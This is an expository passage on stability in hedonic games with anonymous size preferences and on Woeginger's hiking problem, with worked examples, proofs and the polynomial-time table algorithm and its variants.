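A partition is core stable if no set of people would all gain by leaving their groups and forming a new one together. With anonymous preferences, this is easy to check by counting, for each k, the people who prefer size k to the size of their current group. A new group of k people could form exactly when that count is at least k.

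The smallest game with no Nash stable partition has two people. The first prefers to be alone, and the second prefers company. Both rankings are single-peaked because there are only two possible group sizes. If they are apart, the second person joins the first, and if they are together, the first person leaves. Staying apart is individually stable, because the first person would refuse the second. It is also core stable, because the only new group they could form is the pair, which the first person doesn't want.

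A Nash stable partition may not be core stable either. Suppose six people all rank the sizes 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6, from best to worst, and are in two groups of three. Anyone who left to be alone or to join the other group, making it a group of four, would be worse off. But any two of them would be better off forming a group of their own.

Splitting those six people into three pairs passes both tests. Suksompong (2015), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, proved that a Nash stable partition and a core stable one always exist if everyone ranks the sizes alike, even if that ranking isn't single-peaked. Students might share such a ranking if their teacher sets each group a workload that depends on its size and they care only about the workload.

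To find a partition in the core, we repeatedly form a group of the best size that the remaining people can fill. For Nash stability, let $f(k)$ be the value that everyone puts on size k. We give each group of size k the score $f(1)+f(2)+\dots+f(k)$ and add up the scores. If somebody leaves a group of five to join a group of two, the total changes by $f(3)-f(5)$, which is the mover's gain. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the total, so a partition with the highest total is Nash stable.

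The two-person game has no Nash stable partition because the people disagree about which size is better. Single-peaked preferences allow this disagreement, so they can't guarantee Nash stability.

### Moving one at a time

Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) proved in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* that an individually stable partition always exists if preferences over sizes are naturally single-peaked. Their construction starts with everyone alone and follows a particular sequence of moves, each of which benefits the person moving and harms nobody in the group they join. The final partition is also weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other partition would make everybody better off.

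Five people at a small workshop show how such moves work:

| Person | Group sizes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| a | 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| b | 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 |
| c | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 |
| d | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| e | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Everyone starts alone. Then b joins a, and c joins them. Both a and b would welcome a fourth member, but d would rather be alone than in a group of four, and e is happy alone. Only d still wants to move, to join e, but e refuses. The partition is therefore individually stable but not Nash stable.

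The moves could also happen in a different order. Suppose d first joins c, and a and b form a pair. Then c leaves d to join a and b, and d is alone again. A move can therefore make the person left behind worse off, so it isn't obvious that the process has to end. If the people being left could also refuse, it would always end, whatever the preferences, because every move would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) covers rules between these extremes, under which a move needs enough votes in both the group being left and the group being joined.

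Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, proved that when preferences are naturally single-peaked, the moves always end in an individually stable partition, from any starting partition and in whatever order people move.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the moves formed a cycle, and let s be the size of the smallest group that anyone leaves during it. After this departure, s − 1 people remain, and none of them leaves while the group has fewer than s members. The original group has to form again for the cycle to repeat, so some person x must join them. (If s is 1, nobody remains, but there is now one group fewer, so some person x must later leave a group to be alone.) Let L be the size of the group that x leaves. Nobody leaves a group smaller than s, and x gains by moving to a group of size s, so L must be larger than s.

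So x prefers s to L. Because x's preferences are single-peaked, no size above L is better for x than L. From now on, x's group always has either fewer than s members or a size that x prefers to L:

- If x moves again, it is to a better size, and x never leaves a group with fewer than s members.
- If somebody joins a group that has fewer than s members, it grows to s at most. If somebody joins a larger one, x can refuse any change for the worse.
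- If somebody leaves x's group, its size falls by one. It is then either below s or between s and the previous size, both of which x prefers to L. Since single-peaked preferences have no valleys, x prefers the new size to L as well.

So x never returns to a group of size L, and the moves can't form a cycle. There are finitely many partitions, so the process must end.

If nobody is indifferent between two sizes, the process also ends fairly quickly. Brandt and colleagues proved that n people make at most n² moves into larger groups, and that the total number of moves grows no faster than n³. They left open whether the same is true when people may be indifferent.

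The process may still end in a poor partition. The six people in two groups of three have no reason to move, although three pairs would be better for everyone. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's construction avoids this because it starts with everyone alone and chooses the order of the moves.

### Sizes in some other order

As in voting, the axis for group sizes can be any order that fits the rankings. Suppose the workshop consists of exercises done in pairs, so everyone prefers even sizes. Six participants might have rankings such as 4, 6, 2, 5, 3, 1 and 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1. Neither ranking is single-peaked in numerical order, because both place 3 below 2 and 4, but both are single-peaked on the axis 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. Brandt and colleagues call such preferences generally single-peaked, and they showed that this weaker condition does not guarantee an individually stable partition.

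The proof that the moves must end relies on numerical order, because a group that loses a member always shrinks to the next lower number. If the axis has a different order, the next lower number may be anywhere on it. Swapping two neighbouring sizes is enough to make a cycle possible. The following rankings for seven people are all single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7:

| Person | Group sizes from best to worst |
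|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4, 6, 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 6, 7 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7 |

If persons 1 and 2 are together, 3 and 4 are together, and 5, 6 and 7 are together, the following moves are possible:

| Who moves | Change in the mover's group size | Groups after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 3 | {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | {2, 3, 4}, {1, 5, 6, 7} |
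| 2 | 3 to 5 | {3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6, 7} |
| 1 | 5 to 3 | {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6, 7} |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | {2}, {1, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |
| 1 | 3 to 2 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |

Each move benefits the person who makes it, and nobody in the group they join objects, but after six moves everyone is back where they started. The critical move is person 1 leaving the group of five. Five is a favourite size for person 2, who would rather be alone than in the remaining group of four. If someone's preferences are naturally single-peaked and they prefer groups of three and five to being alone, they must also prefer a group of four to being alone.

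These seven people do have an individually stable partition, in which person 1 is alone, 2, 4 and 7 are together, and 3, 5 and 6 are together. Brandt and colleagues constructed a game of 15 people with no such partition by replacing the last three people with eleven who like groups of 13 best and groups of 12 next best. Persons 3 and 4 won't stay in a group of more than three, and the eleven always end up together. Only persons 1 and 2 then have a choice, and they keep following and leaving each other in the same way. The smallest example known before this, by Bogomolnaia and Jackson, had 63 people. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that 15 is the minimum.

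Ballester (2004) proved in *NP-completeness in hedonic games* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game with arbitrary anonymous preferences has a Nash stable, an individually stable or a core stable partition. Even fifteen people can be split into groups in about 1.4 billion ways. Boehmer and Elkind (2019) mention in *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* a later result by Dominik Peters that the Nash stability question stays NP-complete even if people only approve or disapprove of each size, as in Woeginger's hiking problem.

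The problem remains hard when people can move between groups. Brandt and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves from a given starting partition leads to an individually stable one. Deciding whether every sequence does is also intractable, unless P equals NP. When preferences are naturally single-peaked, the answer to both questions is always yes.

### When people can leave together

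Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a core stable partition, even in the natural order. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, in *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, found a counterexample with seven people. A game of this kind has four people of type a, one of type b and two of type c:

| Type | Number of people | Group sizes from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
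| b | 1 | 5, 4, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1 |
| c | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 7, 1 |

Suppose the a's and b form a group of five, and the c's form a pair. The a's prefer six to five, and the c's prefer six to two, so these six people form a new group and leave b alone. Then b and the c's prefer a group of three, so they form one and leave the a's in a group of four. The a's and b would rather be in a group of five, which leads back to the first partition.

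Every other partition fails too. If no group has more than four members, the a's and b all gain by forming a group of five. If all seven people are together, the a's and c's gain by forming a group of six. Each remaining partition contains a group of five or six. Unless that group consists of the a's and b, both c's and at least one other person prefer a group of three to their own.

The game does have an individually stable partition, with the a's and c's in a group of six and b alone. The a's refuse to let b join and make it seven. Each c would prefer a group of three with b and the other c, but the first c to move would be in a pair, which is worse than a group of six. An individually stable partition can therefore still be broken up by people who move together.

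Whether the core is empty can depend on only a few people's preferences. If the c's had the same ranking as b, putting two a's in one group and everyone else in the other would be core stable. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) uses a pair of games like these to show that when a planner has to learn preferences from a sample of groups, no method can always either establish that the core is empty or find a partition that the next sampled group probably won't want to leave. This holds even when everyone's preferences are naturally single-peaked.

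### Being almost in the core

Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games*, weaken the requirement by allowing a small fraction of all possible groups to gain by leaving the partition. For n people with single-peaked preferences over group sizes, in the natural order or any other, their algorithm finds a partition for which this fraction is below $4/2^{n/4}$. With 100 people, that is less than one group in eight million.

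A median argument shows why so few groups need to be a threat. Let m be the median of everyone's favourite sizes along the axis. If we put as many people as possible into groups of size m, at least half of all the people fit. We can choose them so that about a quarter of all the people are in these groups and have a favourite at m or to its left, and another quarter are in these groups and have a favourite at m or to its right.

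Nobody in the second quarter would leave for a size to the left of m, and nobody in the first would leave for a size to the right. Any group that wants to break away must therefore contain nobody from at least one of the two quarters. If we pick a group by tossing a coin for each person, the probability that it contains nobody from a given quarter is about $1/2^{n/4}$.

For arbitrary anonymous preferences, there may be no such size in the middle, and Fioravanti and colleagues' bound is much weaker. It is roughly $4/2^{0.2\sqrt[3]{n}}$, which is below 1 only when there are more than about 1,000 people, so it guarantees nothing for fewer people than that.

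The bound for single-peaked preferences is a small fraction of all groups, but with 40 people it still allows up to about four billion groups that would gain by leaving. The fraction measures risk well only if the groups that might break away are more or less random, but people who would gain by leaving together have a reason to look for one another. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails for some other ways of drawing groups. For example, if the groups come only from the seven people in a game with an empty core, at least one in every 128 possible groups gains by leaving. Their algorithm can also put people in groups that they like less than being alone, though the researchers think it could be modified to avoid this.

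### Groups that differ in their mix

People may also care about who else is in the group. In a hedonic diversity game there are two types of people, and each person cares only about the proportion of each type in the group, much as in the models of neighbourhood choice. Boehmer and Elkind give the example of study groups at a Spanish university, where some French students want to practise their Spanish and others want some French speakers around them. Robert Bredereck, Elkind and Ayumi Igarashi had found an individually stable partition whenever preferences over the proportion are single-peaked. Boehmer and Elkind proved that every game with two types has one, even without single-peaked preferences, and that a simpler algorithm finds it in polynomial time. Single-peaked preferences still matter if people move one at a time without a planner. Brandt and colleagues proved that the moves always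 end if people start alone, are never indifferent, have naturally single-peaked preferences and obey a mild restriction on which moves they make. Without any one of these conditions, the moves can cycle. With three types, there may be no individually stable partition.

Anonymous preferences can also apply where there are no separate groups. In *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026), each person takes a place in a network and cares only about how many of the neighbouring places are occupied. In one version of the model, preferences are single-peaked, and each person has an ideal number of neighbours. Members of a group all get the same group size, so they can't all be satisfied if they want different sizes. In a network, someone who wants one neighbour can sit next to someone who wants three, if the network has places with suitable numbers of links.

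## Woeginger's hiking problem

In a stable partition nobody can gain by moving, but some people may still dislike the size of their group. An organiser who can assign people to groups may instead try to give everyone a group of a size they accept. Suppose the participants of a workshop go hiking in several parties. Each hiker names the smallest and largest party they would accept, and also accepts every size in between. The hiking problem is to decide whether the hikers can split up so that everyone accepts the size of their own party.

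Five hikers are enough to show what is involved:

| Hiker | Approved party sizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 |
| C | 2, 3 |
| D | 3, 4 |
| E | 3, 4, 5 |

Here the answer is yes, because A and B can walk as a pair and C, D and E as a party of three. No other arrangement works. A needs exactly one companion, who has to be B or C. If C goes with A, then D and E need a third person, and the only one left is B, who won't walk in a party of three.

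These approvals are a coarse form of single-peaked preferences, because anyone who has a naturally single-peaked ranking and approves every size ranked above some threshold approves an interval. A partition is called wonderful if everyone approves the size of their own group. Such a partition is stable in every sense discussed so far, since everyone already has one of their best sizes.

The theoretical computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger (2012) posed the problem in a survey, *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*. He asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists and gave the question two stars out of three, meaning that it might be difficult. He liked to explain it to colleagues using hikers as the example, and it became known as the hiking problem. The question stayed open for about a decade, until Constantinescu, Lenzner and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Woeginger's Hiking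 Problem*, found an algorithm whose running time is proportional to at most n^5. They began the work at a seminar in November 2022, the year Woeginger died.

### Choosing activities as well as sizes

Woeginger's question grew out of joint work on a wider problem. In *Group Activity Selection Problem*, Darmann, Elkind and colleagues (2014) describe a workshop that offers a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis competition on a free afternoon. Some of them had faced this problem when they helped organise a seminar. Each person approves or disapproves of every combination of an activity and a number of participants. People tend to want a minimum number on the bus trip, because they share the cost, and a maximum number at table tennis, because they share one table. For the hike they may want both a minimum and a maximum. An assignment is perfect if everyone takes part in an activity and approves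 of it with that number of participants.

The hiking problem is the case with a single activity that any number of groups can do at the same time. It is trivial if hikers set only minimum or only maximum party sizes. If they set only minimums, merging two parties never violates anyone's limit, so it is enough to check whether everyone would accept a single party of all the hikers. If they set only maximums, everyone can walk alone.

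Each party needs a guide, so if there are only a few guides, hikers who set only a maximum party size can't all walk alone. Darmann and colleagues proved that a greedy method still places as many hikers as possible. It sorts the hikers from the largest maximum to the smallest and adds them to one party until the next hiker would object to its size, then starts another. With maximums of 5, 4, 3, 3 and 1, the first three hikers form a party. The fourth won't join a party of four, so he or she starts a second one. The fifth will only walk alone and needs a third guide.

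The problem is easy when the number of parties is small and fixed, whatever sizes people approve. Thirty hikers can form at most three parties in only 91 combinations of sizes. For each combination, a program can use a fast standard algorithm to match hikers to places in parties whose size they approve. Hard instances must therefore have many parties.

Even with interval approvals, the problem remains hard if there are many activities and each can take place only once. Darmann and colleagues prove this by reduction from exact cover, the problem about three-element sets also used to prove that Monroe's rule is hard. Each set becomes an activity, and each element becomes a person who approves the activities whose sets contain it, provided that at least three people take part. Only three people like each activity, so in a perfect assignment each activity has either three participants or none,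 and the activities that take place form an exact cover. The hiking problem avoids this difficulty because all the parties do the same thing.

### One approved size or two

If each hiker approves only one group size, the problem can be solved by division. The hikers who approve only groups of three must form those groups among themselves, which they can do exactly when their number is divisible by three. The same check applies to every other size.

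The problem is NP-hard even if every hiker approves exactly two sizes, which need not be neighbours. Woeginger's survey contains a proof for up to three approved sizes, and Darmann and colleagues proved the result for at most two. Constantinescu and colleagues then proved it for exactly two. They draw each size as a point and each hiker as a line joining the two sizes the hiker approves. Assigning a hiker to a size turns the line into an arrow pointing to that size. A wonderful partition exists exactly when we can choose the directions so that the number of arrows pointing to each size s is a multiple of s, possibly zero.

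Their proof also starts from exact cover. Each element gets its own size M and each three-element set its own size N. There are three kinds of hikers:

| Hikers | How many | Approved sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Element hikers, for each element | M − 1 | M and M + 1 |
| Set hikers, for each set | N − 3 | N − 3 and N |
| Linking hikers, for each element of each set | 1 | M and N |

For example, if an element has size 20 and belongs to a set of size 100, 19 hikers approve 20 and 21, another 97 approve 97 and 100, and one approves 20 and 100.

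The element hikers are too few to fill a party of M + 1, so they all have to join a party of M, which leaves one place that only a linking hiker can take. In the proof, M is at least the number of sets that contain any one element, so there are never enough hikers for a second party of that size. Exactly one linking hiker for each element therefore joins a party of M, and the others have to join parties of N.

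Only the N − 3 set hikers and the set's three linking hikers approve size N, so a party of that size must include all of them. Otherwise, the set hikers form a party of N − 3 by themselves, and all three linking hikers join their elements' parties. Each element's party takes exactly one linking hiker, so the sets whose linking hikers join these parties form an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover determines where to send everyone. A fast method for hikers with two approved sizes would therefore solve exact cover.

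### Placing hikers with low upper limits first

Now suppose that each hiker approves an interval of party sizes and that the organiser knows how many parties of each size to form. The organiser can then fill the parties from the smallest size to the largest. At each size, the candidates are the waiting hikers whose lower limit is no higher than that size. The organiser gives the places to the candidates with the lowest upper limits, because they will run out of options first.

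In the example, suppose the organiser has to form one party of two and one of three. The candidates for the pair are A, B and C. The upper limit is 2 for A and B, and 3 for C, so A and B form the pair. C, D and E then form the party of three. The rule of choosing the candidates with the lowest upper limits first is called earliest due date in job scheduling.

The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how many parties of each size to form. For 100 hikers there are about 190 million combinations of sizes, and this number grows faster than any fixed power of n. A program could instead set the number of parties one size at a time and store intermediate results to avoid repeating work. But it would have to keep track of which hikers were still waiting, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially.

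Constantinescu and colleagues avoid this by placing the hikers in a different order, which depends on the following swap argument. Number the hikers from 1 to n in order of their upper limits, with ties broken in any fixed way. Suppose hiker i comes before hiker j but is in a larger party, although i's lower limit is no higher than the size of j's party. Then i and j can swap places, and both will approve their new sizes:

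- Hiker i moves to a smaller party, which is still no smaller than i's lower limit.
- Hiker j moves to a larger party. Its size is at most i's upper limit, which is at most j's.

For example, hiker F approves party sizes 1 to 3 and is in a party of three with J and K, who both approve only 3. Hiker G approves 2 to 4 and is in a pair with H, who approves only 2. F has the lower upper limit and would also accept a pair, so F and G can swap, which puts F with H and G with J and K.

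A swap doesn't change the number of parties of any size, so the new partition is also wonderful. If we list everyone's party size, starting with the last hiker, each swap raises the first number it changes. No list can therefore come up twice, and since there are only finitely many lists, the swapping must end. So if a wonderful partition exists, there is one in which no such swap is possible, and the algorithm only needs to look for partitions of this kind.

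### Splitting the hikers in two

In a partition where no swap is possible, let s be the size of the party containing the last hiker, who has the highest upper limit. Any other hiker whose lower limit is at most s must be in a party of at most s, because otherwise that hiker and the last one could swap. Any hiker whose lower limit is above s must be in a party larger than s. The other hikers therefore fall into two sets that never share a party, and their lower limits determine which set each belongs to.

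The value of s isn't known in advance, so the program tries every size that the last hiker approves. For each size, it solves the two sets as separate problems, splitting each again around its own last hiker. This is valid because if a partition has no possible swaps, neither does any part of it.

Every set that comes up in this way consists of those among the first i hikers whose lower limits are between two sizes a and b. The numbers i, a and b determine the set, so there are only about n³/2 such sets.

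The program must also track parties that are not yet full. When the last hiker joins a party of size s, the other s − 1 places must go to hikers from the lower set. A fourth number, k, records how many places in an unfinished party are already taken. One number is enough because each set has at most one unfinished party, which always has the largest size that the set may use. The lower set may use sizes up to s, and its unfinished party is the one the last hiker has just started. The upper set may use sizes from s + 1 to b, and its unfinished party is the existing one of size b, if there is one.

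### The table

The entry $T(a,b,i,k)$ concerns those of the first $i$ hikers whose lower limits are between $a$ and $b$. It is true if they can all be placed in parties of approved sizes between $a$ and $b$ so that every party ends up full, given that one party of size $b$ already has $k$ members from outside this set. If $k$ is 0, there is no unfinished party. The entry $T(1,n,n,0)$ is the answer to the hiking problem.

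Let $\ell_i$ and $r_i$ be the lower and upper limits of hiker i. The program fills in the table for i = 0 first, then for i = 1, and so on:

- If i is 0, nobody is left to place. The answer is yes if k is 0 and no otherwise, since the unfinished party can't be filled.
- If $\ell_i$ is not between a and b, hiker i belongs to a different set. The answer is the same as for $T(a,b,i-1,k)$.
- Otherwise, the program tries every size s from $\ell_i$ to the smaller of b and $r_i$. The answer is yes if at least one of them works.

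Whether a size s works depends on earlier entries:

$$s \text{ works if } \begin{cases} T(a,b,i-1,\,(k+1)\bmod b) & \text{when } s=b,\\[2pt] T(a,s,i-1,\,1 \bmod s)\ \text{ and }\ T(s+1,b,i-1,k) & \text{when } s<b. \end{cases}$$

When s = b, hiker i joins the unfinished party or starts a new one of the same size. Taking the count mod b, the remainder after division by b, resets it to 0 once the party is full. When s < b, hiker i starts a party of size s, and the others split into the two sets described above. The expression 1 mod s is 1 unless s = 1, when it is 0, since a party of one is full as soon as it starts.

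To get the partition as well as the answer, the program records which size worked for each entry and follows these choices back from $T(1,n,n,0)$.

The five hikers are already in order of their upper limits, so E is the last. We can write a hiker's letter in place of the number i. The program starts with $T(1,5,E,0)$ and tries sizes 3, 4 and 5 for E. Nobody else approves 5, and only D approves 4, so neither of these works. With size 3, the upper set is empty, because no lower limit is above 3. The lower set is everyone else, and the relevant entry is $T(1,3,D,1)$. These are the main entries that follow:

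| Entry | Hikers left to place | Unfinished party | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(1, 3, D, 1) | A, B, C, D | party of 3 with one member (E) | yes, if D joins it |
| T(1, 3, C, 2) | A, B, C | party of 3 with two members (D, E) | yes, if C joins it |
| T(1, 2, B, 1) | A, B | pair with one member (C) | yes, if A joins it and B walks alone |
| T(3, 3, B, 2) | nobody | party of 3 with two members (D, E) | no |
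| T(1, 3, B, 0) | A, B | none | yes, as a pair |

Hiker C shows why the program needs the fourth number. C approves sizes 2 and 3. If C starts a pair, the program has to check both $T(1,2,B,1)$ and $T(3,3,B,2)$. The first entry is yes, because A can join C while B walks alone. The second is no, because D and E would still be waiting for a third member. Without a record of their unfinished party, the program would accept the pair. If C joins D and E instead, the party is full, the count goes back to 0, and only $T(1,3,B,0)$ is left to check.

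### Running time

Each of the four indices takes at most about n values, so there are at most about n^4 entries. For each entry, the program tries at most n sizes, and each size takes a fixed number of look-ups. The running time is therefore at most proportional to n^5.

The actual number of steps is smaller, because a can't exceed b and k has to be less than b. The program therefore tries at most about n^5/8 sizes in all, which is about 3.4 million for 30 hikers and 1.3 billion for 100. A limit on party sizes reduces the number of trials much further. If nobody approves a party of more than ten, a and b never need to go above ten, and 100 hikers take only about 170,000 trials. With such a limit, the time grows in proportion to the number of hikers.

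For moderate numbers of hikers, the naive method is not much slower than the table. With 100 hikers, trying all 190 million combinations of group sizes and filling the places greedily each time takes about 19 billion steps. With 200 hikers, the naive method needs about 800 trillion steps and the table about 40 billion.

It is not known whether n^5 is the best possible running time. The input is only 2n numbers, so there is a lot of room for improvement, and Constantinescu and colleagues list a faster algorithm as an open question in the slides for a talk on the result. Nobody appears to have published one since, or to have proved that any particular power of n is necessary.

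### Stabbing intervals with limited capacity

The egalitarian version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule led to interval stabbing. The hikers' approved sizes are also intervals, and a party of size s is a point at s that stabs its members' intervals. For the five hikers, the greedy method from committee elections would choose the points 2 and 4, because 2 stabs the intervals of A, B and C, and 4 stabs those of D and E. These points don't give valid parties, because three hikers are too many for a party of two and two are too few for a party of four.

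The missing condition is a limit on how many intervals each point can serve. *Algorithms for capacitated rectangle stabbing and lot sizing with joint set-up costs* (Even, Levi and colleagues, 2008) studies a version with this limit, in which each point also has a cost. The hiking problem becomes this one if the point at s serves at most s intervals and costs s, and any number of copies of each point is allowed. Every copy then costs 1 for each place it offers, so serving n hikers costs at least n, and exactly n only if every place is taken. A wonderful partition therefore exists if and only if the cheapest solution costs n. In the example, one copy of 2 and one copy of 3 cost 5 and serve all five hikers.

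Even and colleagues studied a factory that has orders with due dates. Each production period has a set-up cost and a limit on how many orders it can handle. The factory must schedule production so that every order is ready on time at the lowest total cost, including storage for goods finished early. Their algorithm, which follows an idea from a scheduling paper by Baptiste, uses the same swap and the same kind of four-index table, in mirror image. *Online Flexible Busy Time Scheduling on Heterogeneous Machines* (2024) points out that the algorithm also finds the cheapest schedule for jobs of equal length on machines that can run different numbers of jobs at once.

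Even and colleagues' method takes time proportional to u²p²(u + p) for u intervals and p points, which is of the order of n^5 when both numbers are n. It therefore nearly solved the hiking problem four years before Woeginger posed it. Constantinescu and colleagues connected the method to the hiking problem and simplified its table, which needs only yes-or-no entries because it counts places instead of costs. They also point out that the approach still works if the organiser allows at most one party of each size, which corresponds to having only one copy of each point.

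### Where the proof needs intervals

The algorithm relies on intervals only in the swap argument. When F moves from a party of three to a pair, F approves the pair because 2 is between F's lower limit and 3, which F approves. When G moves the other way, G approves 3 because it is between G's old size and G's upper limit.

A single gap can break this. Suppose F approves 1 and 3 but not 2. As before, G approves 2 to 4, H approves only 2, and J and K approve only 3. The only wonderful partition has F, J and K in one party and G and H in the other, because only G can join H, and J and K then need F as their third member. F and G can no longer swap, because F does not approve 2.

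If we run the algorithm anyway, trying only approved sizes, it misses this partition. When it tries size 2 for G, the last hiker, it puts F in the lower set because F's lower limit is 1. F can then only walk alone, so J and K have no third member. If G joins a party of three instead, H has no companion, and nobody else approves a party of four. The algorithm therefore wrongly returns no. A yes would still be correct, because every yes in the table comes with an actual partition.

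Drawing sizes as points and hikers as lines shows the same thing for hikers with two approved sizes. If the two sizes are always neighbours on an axis, each point has lines to at most two others, so the points form simple chains. In the hard instances, each set's size N is joined to four other sizes, N − 3 and the sizes of three different elements, and no axis can place all four next to N.

Here the axis doesn't have to be in numerical order, although it did when people moved between groups one at a time. Constantinescu and colleagues note that the algorithm works for any fixed order of the sizes in which everyone's approved sizes form an interval. The swap argument depends only on the positions of two parties on the axis, and a party's size matters only for deciding when it is full. In the workshop with exercises done in pairs, for example, one person might approve 2 and 4, and another 4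 and 6. Both sets are intervals on the axis 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. The test for rankings that uses a table of zeros and ones can also find such an axis if there is one.

### Two activities instead of one

The algorithm doesn't extend to two activities, even if any number of groups can do each. Suppose people can walk or cycle, and each person approves an interval of group sizes for walking and another for cycling. We can draw each person as a rectangle whose width covers their walking sizes and whose height covers their cycling sizes. A vertical line then represents a walking group, a horizontal line represents a cycling group, and each person needs a line that crosses their rectangle. Hassin and Megiddo, cited by Even and colleagues, proved that stabbing rectangles with as few lines as possible is NP-hard even without capacities.

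The construction for two approved sizes shows that the version with activities is NP-hard too. Let the sizes M and N − 3 be for walking, and M + 1 and N for cycling. Every hiker in the construction then approves one walking size and one cycling size, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So this version is hard even if everyone approves only one size per activity, the shortest possible interval. The hiking problem is easy because one axis contains all of a person's options.

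Another variant puts the limits on the groups instead of the people. In *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026), Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues fix the number of groups, give each its own minimum and maximum size, and let people care about who is in their group. They ask whether there is a partition in which nobody would rather be alone. Without the limits there always is, because everyone can be alone. They found that with the limits, even the cases solvable in polynomial time need surprisingly intricate arguments.

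## Group sizes when not everyone can be satisfied

When the hikers have no wonderful partition, the organiser has to disappoint somebody. Take the same five hikers, but suppose E now approves only parties of four or five:

| Hiker | Approved party sizes |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 |
| C | 2, 3 |
| D | 3, 4 |
| E | 4, 5 |

Only D and E approve a party of four, and only E approves a party of five, so E can't belong to any party that all its members accept.

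The organiser could send some hikers home so that the rest have a wonderful partition. E has to go home, and then D does too, because only C and D approve a party of three. The others can hike if A goes with C and B walks alone. So at least two hikers must stay home, and sending D and E home leaves three satisfied.

If all five must hike, the organiser can satisfy four of them by putting A with B, and C with D and E. E dislikes a party of three, but C and D need a third member. The organiser can always satisfy at least as many people by keeping everyone on the hike as by sending some home, because those who would have gone home can form their own party. Keeping everyone may satisfy more people, because a dissatisfied hiker can bring someone else's party up to the size its members want.

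### Sending as few hikers home as possible

Constantinescu, Lenzner and colleagues solve both versions by adapting the table for the hiking problem. To find the fewest exclusions, the program replaces each yes or no with a number $M(a,b,i,k)$, the smallest number of hikers to send home from the same set so that the rest fit. When nobody is left to place, a yes becomes 0 and a no becomes infinity. Where the original program only tries sizes for hiker i, the new one calculates

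$$M(a,b,i,k)=\min\Bigl\{\,1+M(a,b,i-1,k),\ \min_{s}F_s\Bigr\}.$$

The first option sends hiker i home, which adds one exclusion. The others place the hiker in a party of size s, and $F_s$ is the number of exclusions this requires. The program finds $F_s$ from the same entries as in the original table, but when the hikers split into two sets, it adds the exclusions from both. The swap argument still holds, because it applies to whichever hikers remain. Each entry needs one extra look-up, so the running time is still proportional to at most n^5.

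In the example, the program starts with E. Placing E in a party of four or five gives an infinite value, because too few others approve those sizes to fill the party. E therefore goes home, and so does D for the same reason. The remaining entry is 0, so the answer is 2.

An organiser may care more about some hikers than others, perhaps because one is the invited speaker or had an unsuitable group last year. If each hiker $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and $w_i$ replaces the 1 in the formula, the program minimises the total weight of the hikers who stay home, in the same running time.

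Hikers may also have a reason to lie. If D claims to accept a pair as well, only E has to stay home, and A, B, C and D hike in two pairs. D gains if D would rather hike in a pair than stay home. In the slides for a talk on the result, Constantinescu and colleagues list the strategic side of these variants as an open problem.

### Satisfying as many hikers as possible

When everyone must hike, the program has to use dissatisfied hikers to fill places, so it adds dummy hikers, who approve every size. To find out whether all but k of the n hikers can be satisfied, we add k dummies and ask whether we can remove exactly k of the n + k hikers so that the rest have a wonderful partition. If so, the real hikers we removed take the places of the remaining dummies, and at most k real hikers are dissatisfied. We must remove exactly k hikers so that n places remain, one for each real hiker.

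With k = 1 in the example, there are six hikers, counting the dummy, and we remove E. A and B form a pair, C and D form a party of three with the dummy, and E then takes the dummy's place. There is no solution with k = 0, so at most four hikers can be satisfied.

To count removals exactly, the table needs a fifth index, r, for the number of hikers still to remove from a set. When hiker i starts a party of size s and the others split into two sets, the program has to try every way of dividing the r removals between the two sets. When it was minimising exclusions, it only had to add the two minimums. The table now has about n^5 entries, and each requires trying up to n sizes and n divisions, so the running time is at most proportional to n^7. For 30 hikers, n^5 is about 24 million and n^7 is about 22 billion.

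The program also has to find the smallest k that works. Any larger k works too, so the program can use binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each run. The total time is then proportional to n^7 log n.

According to Constantinescu and colleagues' slides, the search isn't necessary, so n^7 is enough. One way to avoid it is to add n dummies at once, remove exactly n of the 2n hikers, and store the smallest number of real hikers among those removed.

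Weights can change the answer. If E is the invited speaker and counts three times as much as anyone else, it is better to put A, C, D and E in a party of four and let B walk alone. This satisfies B, D and E, for a total weight of 5, compared with 4 for the earlier solution. Constantinescu and colleagues solve the weighted version in time proportional to n^8 by trying every k. Adding n zero-weight dummies at once reduces this to n^7 as well.

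### Ideal sizes and a shared cost function

So far, a hiker who wanted a party of four or five has been equally unhappy in a party of three and in no party at all. Now suppose that each hiker names an ideal size, and that cost(x, s) measures how unhappy a hiker with ideal size x is in a party of size s. The cost never falls as x and s move further apart, so each hiker's preferences are single-peaked. The function is the same for everyone and could be, for example, the distance |x − s| or its square. The organiser wants to minimise either the total cost (the utilitarian aim) or the cost to the worst-off hiker (the egalitarian aim).

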